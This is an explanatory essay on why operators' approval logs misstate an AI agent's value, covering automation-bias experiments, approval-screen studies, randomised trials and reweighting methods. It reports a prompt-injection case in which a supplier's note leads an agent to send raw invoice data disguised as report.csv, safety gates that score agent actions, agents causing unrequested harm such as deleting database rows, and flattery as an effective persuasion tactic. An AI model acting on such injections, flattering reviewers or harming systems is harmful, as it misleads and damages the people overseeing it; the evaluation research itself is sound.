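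*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' treatment decisions with and without an AI model's predictions. The 259 clinicians read cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician chose treatments for three patients alone, then for six with the model's predictions.

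| Conditions that the model got wrong | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing a wrong prediction from the model lowered clinicians' share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%, and that 12-point drop is the best estimate of the prediction's effect. The cases were hard, and clinicians working alone were already wrong 38% of the time, so deference can't explain most of the errors they made with the model. The first three cases always came without AI, so order may also have had some effect on the results.

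The third row of the table shows a remedy called selective prediction, in which the software withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. Clinicians in this group instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%, and the remaining gap from 62% could be chance. Clinicians stopped giving unneeded treatments at the higher rate, but they went on missing needed ones. They seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Hiding a suggestion therefore didn't restore the judgment people make without one. The researchers also hid a few correct predictions, and they chose which predictions to hide using the true diagnoses, which a hospital wouldn't have in time.

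People resist a suggestion better when they already hold a firm view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, those least sure of their own answer switched 81.8% of the time, and those most sure switched 35.9% of the time. The percentages are rough because they come from an after-the-fact analysis of 206 trials from 27 people. An operator reviewing a coding agent's patch has often formed no answer beforehand, so they are probably closer to the unsure participants.

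Operators' attitudes to AI matter as well. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had answered a survey on AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. The experiment didn't assign people their attitudes, so it doesn't prove that enthusiasm causes carelessness. But a company that gets most of its verdicts from its keenest users may be getting them from the people most inclined to approve.

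Evidence is mixed on whether money makes people less deferential. The bonus had no clear effect in the emissions task. Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best, or that £0.75 for the top tenth was too little to matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and made participants more confident and less accurate. When participants earned money for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

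The two findings are consistent if payment helps people who could have done better by trusting themselves and does nothing for people who can't do the task. On this reading, automation bias is partly inattention, and higher stakes can reduce it. Anchoring is harder to fix by urging people to try harder, because it affects people who are already trying. Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the agent's might work, but it would lose much of the time the agent saves.

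### Confident and fluent wording

Language models often sound certain when they are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found this pattern in several languages, and found that readers relied heavily on such wording. A model's certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which the increase in confidence persisted after the AI was gone.

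To separate the effect of wording from that of correctness, an experimenter has to change what the AI says about an action without changing the action. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) did this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person who can't see the board describes a puzzle piece, and an AI model that can see the pieces picks one and places it. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, with different groups seeing different messages about the same placements, and asked them whether they would accept each placement.

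| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Correct placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed when the model's own estimate was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

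With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong placements equally often, so their verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time, yet its approval rate would have been nearly 79%.

The second and third rows show the effect of confidence most clearly, because both groups read the same descriptions. Adding an expression of doubt to wrong placements cut their acceptance from 59% to 34%. However, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added doubt only to those. An agent has to estimate for itself whether it has erred, and this model did so poorly. When a correct placement carried an expression of doubt, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, although this group had only 13 placements. Acceptance of wrong placements without expressed doubt rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, but the difference could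 be chance.

Participants followed the wording whether or not it was justified. Instructing an agent to hedge more would therefore lower its approval rate without necessarily making the verdicts more informative. Two agents that are correct equally often but differ in tone can get quite different scores, and the more assertive one will usually score higher. The participants were judging recordings rather than working on something they cared about, so the effect sizes may not hold elsewhere.

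The last row suggests that wording had so much influence because people relied on tone when they had little other information. Participants who could see the board accepted only 30% of wrong placements, even though they read the original message and thought the AI sounded almost as confident as participants who read it without seeing the board did.

### Missing information

Operators often can't see what the action they are approving will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In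 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. Because the reports are complaints rather than a sample of ordinary use, they don't show how often prompts mislead people.

Sometimes an operator can't see the problem even from the full command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

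Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
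| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came with additional facts. The final screen put the user's restriction at the top and stated in a sentence what the action would do in combination with earlier steps, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but it added no facts. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, this arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It may have helped, but the study was too small to establish that.

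With the conventional prompt, the software didn't show volunteers the evidence they needed to catch many of the unsafe requests they approved, so telling them to concentrate would have achieved little. But even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. With each of the two fullest screens, they approved 7 of the 30 requests whose violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

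Half of the requests in this study were malicious, a rate high enough to keep operators alert. An operator who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share. The delay also matters more outside the laboratory. Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the final screen than with the conventional prompt, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Operators who face that delay may stop reading or switch the prompts off, so a screen that supplies missing information can make them inattentive again unless the software also asks for fewer approvals.

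### Missing knowledge

An operator can see all the relevant facts and still not know what they mean. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of errors in which a figure was miswritten, such as by confusing two digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of errors that required them to interpret the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

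Some participants may not have read the rules, but inattention is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the same people took enough care to catch swapped digits. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so an analyst who uses decision times to pick out careless approvals in an agent's log could miss most errors of this sort. In code review, the equivalent of swapped digits is a wrong variable name, and the equivalent of a misread rule might be a change that breaks an assumption made elsewhere in the system. A reviewer's approval is much better evidence that the variable names are right than that those assumptions still hold.

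Operators learn over time which agents deserve their trust only if somebody tells them when an agent was wrong, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. University students answered difficult two-choice questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to side with the reliable model 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, with no clear difference between the two.

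Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The result therefore applies to people who can't check the advice themselves. A senior engineer reviewing familiar code is better able to do so. Difficulty checking the advice may also explain why early AI accuracy made no difference in the emissions task. Beck and colleagues don't describe any feedback on the answers, so participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start may never have realised that they were wrong.

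Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these conversations. This becomes a larger problem once agents learn from the verdicts. The students' trust in the models also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Operators find out within seconds that a program won't start, but may never find out that a rewritten query drops a few rows. So they will learn to distrust an agent that causes crashes sooner than one that loses data.

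## What would have happened without the agent

If an operator approved every correct proposal and rejected every wrong one, the log would show exactly how often the agent was right, but not how much it helped.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the agent gets 80 right. The operator approves those 80, does the other 20 by hand and gets 12 of them right, so 92 tasks end well. The verdicts are the same whether the operator would have got 90 or 60 tasks right alone, but the agent added two correct results in the first case and 32 in the second.

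Rejected proposals can also affect how the operator does the task. A wrong patch may lead them to the file that contains the fault or send them looking in the wrong place, so they might not have got the same 12 tasks right without seeing the agent's attempts. A verdict also covers only the proposal the operator saw. An operator can correctly approve a database query that takes ten seconds and never learn that another agent would have written one that takes one second.

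### Person alone, person with agent, agent alone

Measuring an agent's value means comparing different ways of doing the same work. Comparing people who have the agent with people who don't shows whether it is worth providing, and comparing people who have it with the agent alone shows whether their review is worth the time it takes. If the job will go to either a person or the agent, the relevant comparison is between the two working separately. An approval rate describes only people working with the agent, so it can't answer any of these questions.

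*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical analysis, names the possible results. If a person is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with the AI, the result is augmentation, because the AI improved the person's decisions. But if the AI alone is right 90% of the time, the better choice is automation, in which the AI decides without the person. Complementarity requires the pair to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Impairment means that the person does worse with the AI than without it.

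The analysis also explains how a person with good advice can do worse than the adviser. People may treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when they and the AI have relied on the same information, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. If a misleading comment in the code has fooled both the operator and the agent, their agreement is no evidence that the code is right, but it may make the operator more confident. In the model, even people who make this mistake benefit from an AI whose information overlaps little with theirs. As the AI improves, though, it eventually does better alone than they do with its help.

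### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to compare the three arrangements when a person must make the final decision. They applied it to a randomized trial in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail, and a computer-generated score recommends one or the other. Whether the judge saw the recommendation was decided at random for each case.

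The judge can make two kinds of mistake. In a harmful release, the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then misses a court date or commits a crime. In a case of unnecessary bail, the judge demands cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The court can count harmful releases, but because of selective labels it can't count cases of unnecessary bail, so it doesn't know the judge's error rate with or without the recommendation.

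It can still work out the difference between the two error rates. Everyone who would cause no harm on a signature bond receives either a signature bond or cash bail, so:

P(cash bail and no harm if released) = P(no harm if released) − P(released and no harm)

The first term on the right is unknown. But because chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, it is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from sampling error. When an analyst subtracts one arm from the other, the unknown term cancels:

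change in unnecessary bail = P(released and no harm, recommendation hidden) − P(released and no harm, recommendation shown)

The court observes both of these. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each arm, let N be the number who would cause no harm if released:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no harm | 600 | 580 |
| Released, harm | 150 | 120 |
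| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |
| Unnecessary bail | N − 600 | N − 580 |
| All errors | N − 450 | N − 460 |

N could be anything from 600 to 850, so the judge's error rate without the recommendation could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. Whatever N is, showing the recommendation reduces errors by 10 per 1,000.

That total gives both mistakes equal weight. The recommendation prevented 30 harmful releases and added 20 cases of unnecessary bail, so it did more harm than good if one case of unnecessary bail is more than 1.5 times as bad as one harmful release. Ben-Michael and colleagues include such a weight in their method because people disagree about how bad each mistake is.

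The same design would suit an AI reviewer that advises a person whether to merge or block code changes. The team would hide the advice for a random half of the changes and check every merged change for faults afterwards. It could then estimate how much the advice changed the person's error rate without running the blocked changes. The team would have to check both halves equally thoroughly, and it would miss faults that take months to appear.

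### Why the trial can only bound the agent alone

No one in the trial had bail set by the recommendation alone, but the researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case. If it agreed with the judge's decision, both were right or both were wrong. If the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, that person's later behaviour showed which was right. But if the score recommended release and the judge demanded cash, the researchers couldn't observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

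Among the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation, the score was harsher than the judge in 195 and more lenient in 89. The outcomes show which was right in the 195 cases but not in the 89, which make up 9.4% of the total. The data therefore give only a range for the difference between the score's error rate and the judge's. The range is almost 19 percentage points wide, because the score could have been right in all 89 cases or wrong in all of them. Adding the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation can narrow the range. It also tends to be narrower when the judge's decisions mostly agree with the recommendations.

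This approach works even for an AI that wasn't in the trial. Researchers only need to calculate what the new system would have recommended in each old case. A company could use one randomised trial to compare several automatic reviewers with its staff, although some of the ranges might be too wide to identify the best.

### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled in the trial, so the results are interim. The score used nine facts about criminal history and age to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula then turned the predictions into a recommendation.

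The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so the recommendation probably influenced the judge. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in both arms, so the recommendation seems to have changed which people had to pay without making the judge noticeably harsher overall. It didn't significantly change the rate of errors for any of the three outcomes.

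An evaluator who counted agreement as approval would have rated the score at about 75% and might have called it useful. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, and the extra agreement brought no measurable benefit.

The score alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the bounds showed that following it would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail. Its overall error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher. The strength of the case against it depends on how one weighs the mistakes. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a harmful release, while for violent crime it only had to count 0.35 times as much.

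The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the facts the score uses and asked it to decide. It too required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is now old, and it had only a short list of facts, while the judge had information from the hearing, so the result doesn't show how a current model with the full file would perform.

In these comparisons, whether a decision is correct depends on what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. They don't show whether cash bail would have prevented the misconduct. Some people might miss court either way, and demanding cash from them counts as correct even if it achieves nothing. The same problem arises when an operator correctly rejects a dangerous command and the agent causes the same damage by another route.

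### Where the design strains for agents

The unknown term cancels because the arrested person is the same whether or not the judge sees a score. A coding agent changes what the operator is deciding about, because the operator reviews the agent's patch instead of writing one. The chance that a patch would be harmless if merged can then differ between the arms, so the unknown term no longer cancels. The design can test an AI that advises on somebody else's code, but measuring the value of an agent that writes code requires comparing the finished work.

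An agent can also affect the outcome before the operator decides. It may have changed files or sent a message while preparing the proposal, and rejecting the proposal doesn't undo those actions. In the bail trial, by contrast, the researchers could reasonably assume that the score affected an arrested person only through the judge's decision.

The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change the next decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, argue that this is often false, because people learn to trust a tool, tire of its alerts or lose practice at working without it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no effects carrying over between cases, though its test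 may have been too weak to detect them.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of using a tool for the first time from habituation, the further change that comes with repeated use. The total effect is the sum of the two. If a tool initially raises accuracy by five percentage points and habituation then lowers it by eight, the tool would look useful in a short trial, but people who use it all the time would end up three percentage points less accurate than if they had never had it.

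A longer trial that randomises case by case has a different problem, because the operator who decides cases without the tool has been using it on the others. If using it has made the operator less skilled, the unassisted cases will go worse than they would for someone who had never used the tool, which makes the tool look better. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop at different times. The results of those who stop would show how relying on the tool had affected their skills.

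This would help with coding agents, but it wouldn't remove every link between the groups. Code that an agent writes on Monday becomes part of the project an unassisted colleague works on later in the week. The colleague will also work faster if the agent left the code tidier, or slower if it left a mess, so the comparison understates the agent's benefit or harm. Randomising whole projects would avoid this, but it takes many projects to get a precise answer.

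### Reviewing some steps at random

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a company may want to know which steps a person should review. Ordinary logs are a poor guide. Operators intervene when something looks wrong, so runs with an intervention may fail more often than runs without one, even if each intervention helps.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solve this by randomising within the run. Each time the agent reaches a step that qualifies for review, such as a call to an outside tool, the software chooses at random whether to send the step to review or run it directly, and the agent then carries on. Comparing final outcomes shows the effect of review at that kind of step, including its effects on everything the agent did afterwards.

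The value of a review depends on what happens later in the run. Reviewing an order cancellation may matter less if someone will review the refund that follows. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of one review both when later steps still have a random chance of review and when nobody reviews them. They also estimate the gain from a complete rule, such as reviewing every cancellation, compared with never reviewing. Adding up the effects of individual reviews doesn't generally give this gain, because a review can change which steps the agent takes next. The estimates for complete rules and for later steps without review also rely on statistical modelling that the random assignment of reviews doesn't justify by itself.

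The researchers tested this on τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated shoppers, and found that review made success more likely for several groups of order-handling actions. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the effects varied with the agent and the ability the task required. A company could use these results to review only the steps where review helps, though simulated customers may be a poor substitute for its own.

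### Replaying old logs

Randomised trials take time and expose real users to whatever risk the company is testing, so evaluators may want to use old logs to estimate what a different rule would have done. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. Their main example is a monitor that scores the danger of each action an agent proposes and a gate that acts on the score. The evaluator replays each logged run under a new gate until the new gate would have acted differently from the old one.

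If the new gate would have made the same decisions throughout the run, the log already contains the result. If the new gate would have ended the run, the log contains everything up to that point, and the company only has to decide how to value a stopped task. If the new gate would have refused the action and let the agent try again, the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done next.

Even the effect of simply stopping a run can be impossible to evaluate if the log doesn't record when harm occurred. Zhao and colleagues describe a four-step run with danger scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that stops anything above 0.94 would end it at the third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came at the second step, before the gate would have acted, or at the fourth, which the gate would have prevented. In their experiments, leaving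 out the time of harm raised the lowest limit on harm they could certify by up to 2.5 times. More runs logged the same way wouldn't have solved this, because they would also have lacked the time of harm.

The researchers also tested two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. They couldn't determine from a log of 7,200 runs whether either gate was acceptable. They then restored saved copies of the agent's working environment and reran only the runs that each gate would have blocked. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests and needed about half as many calls to the agent.

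Replay works best when the old system was more permissive than the new one, because the log then contains the actions the new system would stop. It can't evaluate a rule more permissive than the operator in the same way, because the commands the operator rejected never ran. Replay assumes that everything else stays the same and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers told the agent about a gate, replay no longer predicted live behaviour correctly.

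Replay can help compare automatic controls on an agent, but it can't recover what a person would have done without the agent. Zhao and colleagues can replay a gate because it follows a known rule and gives the same answer each time. Nobody can rerun an operator's response to a prompt from last March, because the operator has since gained experience and remembers what happened.

### When users choose for themselves

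Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved Claude Code sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, a comparison that illustrates what can go wrong without random assignment. Users in both groups had the agent, so the study compared two ways of supervising it. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

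Users chose which mode to work in. People responsible for live databases may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, while people experimenting on a spare machine may have switched to auto mode. The manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally safe. They could instead contain less if cautious users kept manual approval and would have had fewer accidents in either mode. We can't tell from the figures which effect was larger.

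The sessions also came only from those that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, in accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Estimating the risk of an ordinary session from Anthropic's figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode would require knowing what share of all sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, for example, those percentages would give about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags simply because they run longer.

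Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode could well have caused some of this difference, since people who don't have to answer prompts can leave the agent running. But heavy users have the most to gain from fewer prompts and were probably producing more pull requests already. A count of pull requests also doesn't show how much each was worth or how long colleagues spent reviewing it.

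Even without randomising, researchers can sometimes get better estimates by following the same organisations over time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared how each firm changed after adoption with how other firms changed over the same period. This removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as one having better engineers, but the estimate is still biased if firms adopt AI just as they begin to grow for some other reason.

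Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but the firms' software output didn't rise in proportion. With agents, the reason was code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An individual developer may therefore get more done while the colleague who checks the code has more work. The developer's verdicts on the agent wouldn't reflect that extra work.

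### Developers with and without AI

METR's early-2025 experiment remains a useful example of how to measure the counterfactual. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Without the AI-free tasks for comparison, METR would have had only the developers' impression that AI was saving them time, and would have missed that it was slowing them down.

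METR began a larger version of the experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results suggest that AI had become more helpful since the first experiment, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the estimates were unreliable and probably understated the time saved.

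Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which excluded people who expected the largest benefits. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Randomisation makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't account for tasks that developers never submit or finish.

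Developers found it harder to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation or tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two groups of tasks didn't always produce equivalent work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much the missing work could matter. It estimates a 20% speed-up if the missing tasks are given the same weight as the observed ones and other assumptions also favour AI. This is a scenario rather than a best guess, and it depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody timed.

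Asking people directly avoids the need to take AI away, but the answers again depend on their perception. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's experiment at about that time found a slowdown. The two results could both be right, since the people and the measures differ, but METR has other reasons to suspect exaggeration. It examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

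One of METR's ideas for a future survey is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them to make the question less hypothetical. An employee's answer might still be a poor measure of AI's value, because the employer receives much of the benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI model and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

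The result comes from a single task, and it measures the advantage of one model over another, not the value of having AI at all. Verdicts don't measure that advantage either. Participants who used Opus 4.6 could have judged every one of its proposals correctly without knowing that another model would have got them to the same point in little more than half the time.

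## Reweighting the proposals that were checked

In the running example, looking only at the 300 proposals the operator checked, an analyst estimated that the agent was correct 76.7% of the time, when the true rate was 80%. Two biases affect that estimate. Statisticians correct for the operator's choice of what to check by weighting, and for mistakes in the verdicts by using a misclassification correction.

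### Weighting by the chance of being checked

Suppose the log records whether each proposal changes the live production system or is routine, and the operator checks most of the production changes but few of the routine ones. Suppose also, for now, that we know which of the 300 checked proposals were correct.

| | Production | Routine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 100 | 300 |
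| Checked and correct | 112 | 88 | 200 |
| Checked and wrong | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Propensity | 80% | 13.3% | |
| Weight (1 ÷ propensity) | 1.25 | 7.5 | |

Among the checked proposals, 200 of 300 are correct, or 66.7%. That is too low because production changes make up two thirds of the checked proposals but only a quarter of all proposals, and they are wrong more often. Inverse propensity weighting restores the balance by counting each checked proposal 1/e(x) times, where x stands for the recorded facts about the proposal and e(x) is its propensity, the chance that the operator checks it. A checked production change counts 1.25 times and a checked routine change 7.5 times:

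112 ÷ 0.8 + 88 ÷ (100/750) = 140 + 660 = 800

Out of 1,000 proposals, that gives the true 80%.

In general, let C be 1 if the operator checks a proposal and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the proposal is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With N proposals in total, the estimate is

correctness = (1/N) × sum of C × Y ÷ e(x)

To see why this works, suppose the operator checks a fraction e(x) of the proposals that share the same recorded facts x. If the choice of which of these to check is unrelated to whether they are correct, the checked ones are correct as often as the rest, so the average of C × Y is e(x) × P(correct given x). Dividing by e(x) leaves P(correct given x), and averaging over all the proposals gives P(correct).

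The argument relies on two conditions. Whether a proposal is checked must depend only on recorded facts and chance, and every kind of proposal must have a propensity above zero, which is called overlap. In the example, the first condition means that the 50 unchecked production changes are wrong as often as the 200 checked ones (44%), and the 650 unchecked routine changes are wrong as often as the 100 checked ones (12%). That makes 22 and 78 wrong proposals, which add up to the example's 100 unchecked errors. In a real log, nobody could confirm that these rates match without looking at the unchecked proposals.

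The analyst also has to know which proposals the operator checked. Often the record contains only the ratings, so an analyst may treat some approvals given without checking as informed ones.

### From surveys to recommender systems

Survey statisticians developed this kind of weighting for samples they deliberately drew with unequal probabilities. Penn State's course page *Unequal Probability Sampling* uses the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. Most firms are small but large firms have many of the openings, so it makes sense to sample large firms more often. The plain average is then too high, and dividing each firm's count by its chance of selection corrects it. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sampling with unequal probabilities in 1943, for designs that can draw the same unit twice. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz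 and Thompson, 1952) introduced the estimator that works with or without repeated draws, and the formula above has the same form.

A survey designer chooses the selection probabilities and so knows them. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, dealt with medical and social data in which nobody had chosen the probabilities. They defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given the recorded facts about them, and proved that adjusting for this one number removes the bias due to all of those facts. A researcher therefore doesn't have to match people on age, income and every other recorded fact at once. Rosenbaum and Rubin used the score to match and group people rather than to weight them. Their proof requires that treatment be unrelated to the potential outcomes once the recorded facts are held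 fixed. Randomisation guarantees this, but they point out that without it researchers usually don't know whether the condition holds.

They also require every propensity to lie strictly between zero and one, because comparing treatments requires some people who had the treatment and some who didn't. An analyst estimating correctness doesn't need unchecked proposals, so it is not a problem if operators always check a certain kind of proposal, but it is a problem if they never check one.

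*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to systems that recommend films and songs. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so the available ratings are a poor sample of how all viewers would rate all films. In one experiment, the researchers started with a complete table of film ratings and revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings much more likely to be revealed. They then scored two deliberately flawed rating predictors. One predicted five stars for some ratings that were actually one star, and the other did so for the same number of four-star ratings.

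| | True average error | Estimate from revealed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes one star for five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes four stars for five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimates ranked the worse predictor first because the revealed ratings included few of the one-star films on which it failed. A comparison based on checked proposals would similarly favor an agent that errs mainly in work operators rarely check.

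The researchers knew the propensities exactly in this experiment because they had set them. When they instead estimated the propensities using a small random sample of ratings, weighting still never did worse than ignoring the problem. An ordinary verdict log doesn't contain such a sample.

### Correcting the operator's mistakes

In practice, the log contains verdicts on the 300 checked proposals rather than the truth about them. The operator in the example approves 95% of the correct proposals it checks and 40% of the wrong ones. If these rates are the same for both kinds of change, the operator approves on average 0.95 × 112 + 0.40 × 88 = 141.6 of the checked production changes and 0.95 × 88 + 0.40 × 12 = 88.4 of the checked routine ones. Weighting gives

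141.6 ÷ 0.8 + 88.4 ÷ (100/750) = 177 + 663 = 840

or 84%. That matches the approval rate found earlier for an operator who checks everything, and it is slightly further from the true 80% than the unweighted 76.7% was. The two biases had partly cancelled, and weighting removed only one of them.

The misclassification correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, removes the other. It is the approval-rate identity solved for correctness:

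P(correct) = (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80

The error rates must describe the same verdicts as the approval rate. Over all 1,000 proposals, including those approved without checking, the operator approves 98.75% of correct proposals and 70% of wrong ones. An analyst who combined those rates with the weighted approval rate of 84% would wrongly calculate that 49% of proposals were correct.

The two error rates have to come from outside the log, for example from an audit sample or from seeded errors. An approval rate of 84% fits an agent that is correct 80% of the time with an operator who approves 40% of errors. It fits equally well with an agent that is correct 70% of the time and an operator who approves 58% of errors. More verdicts of the same kind would make the 84% more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

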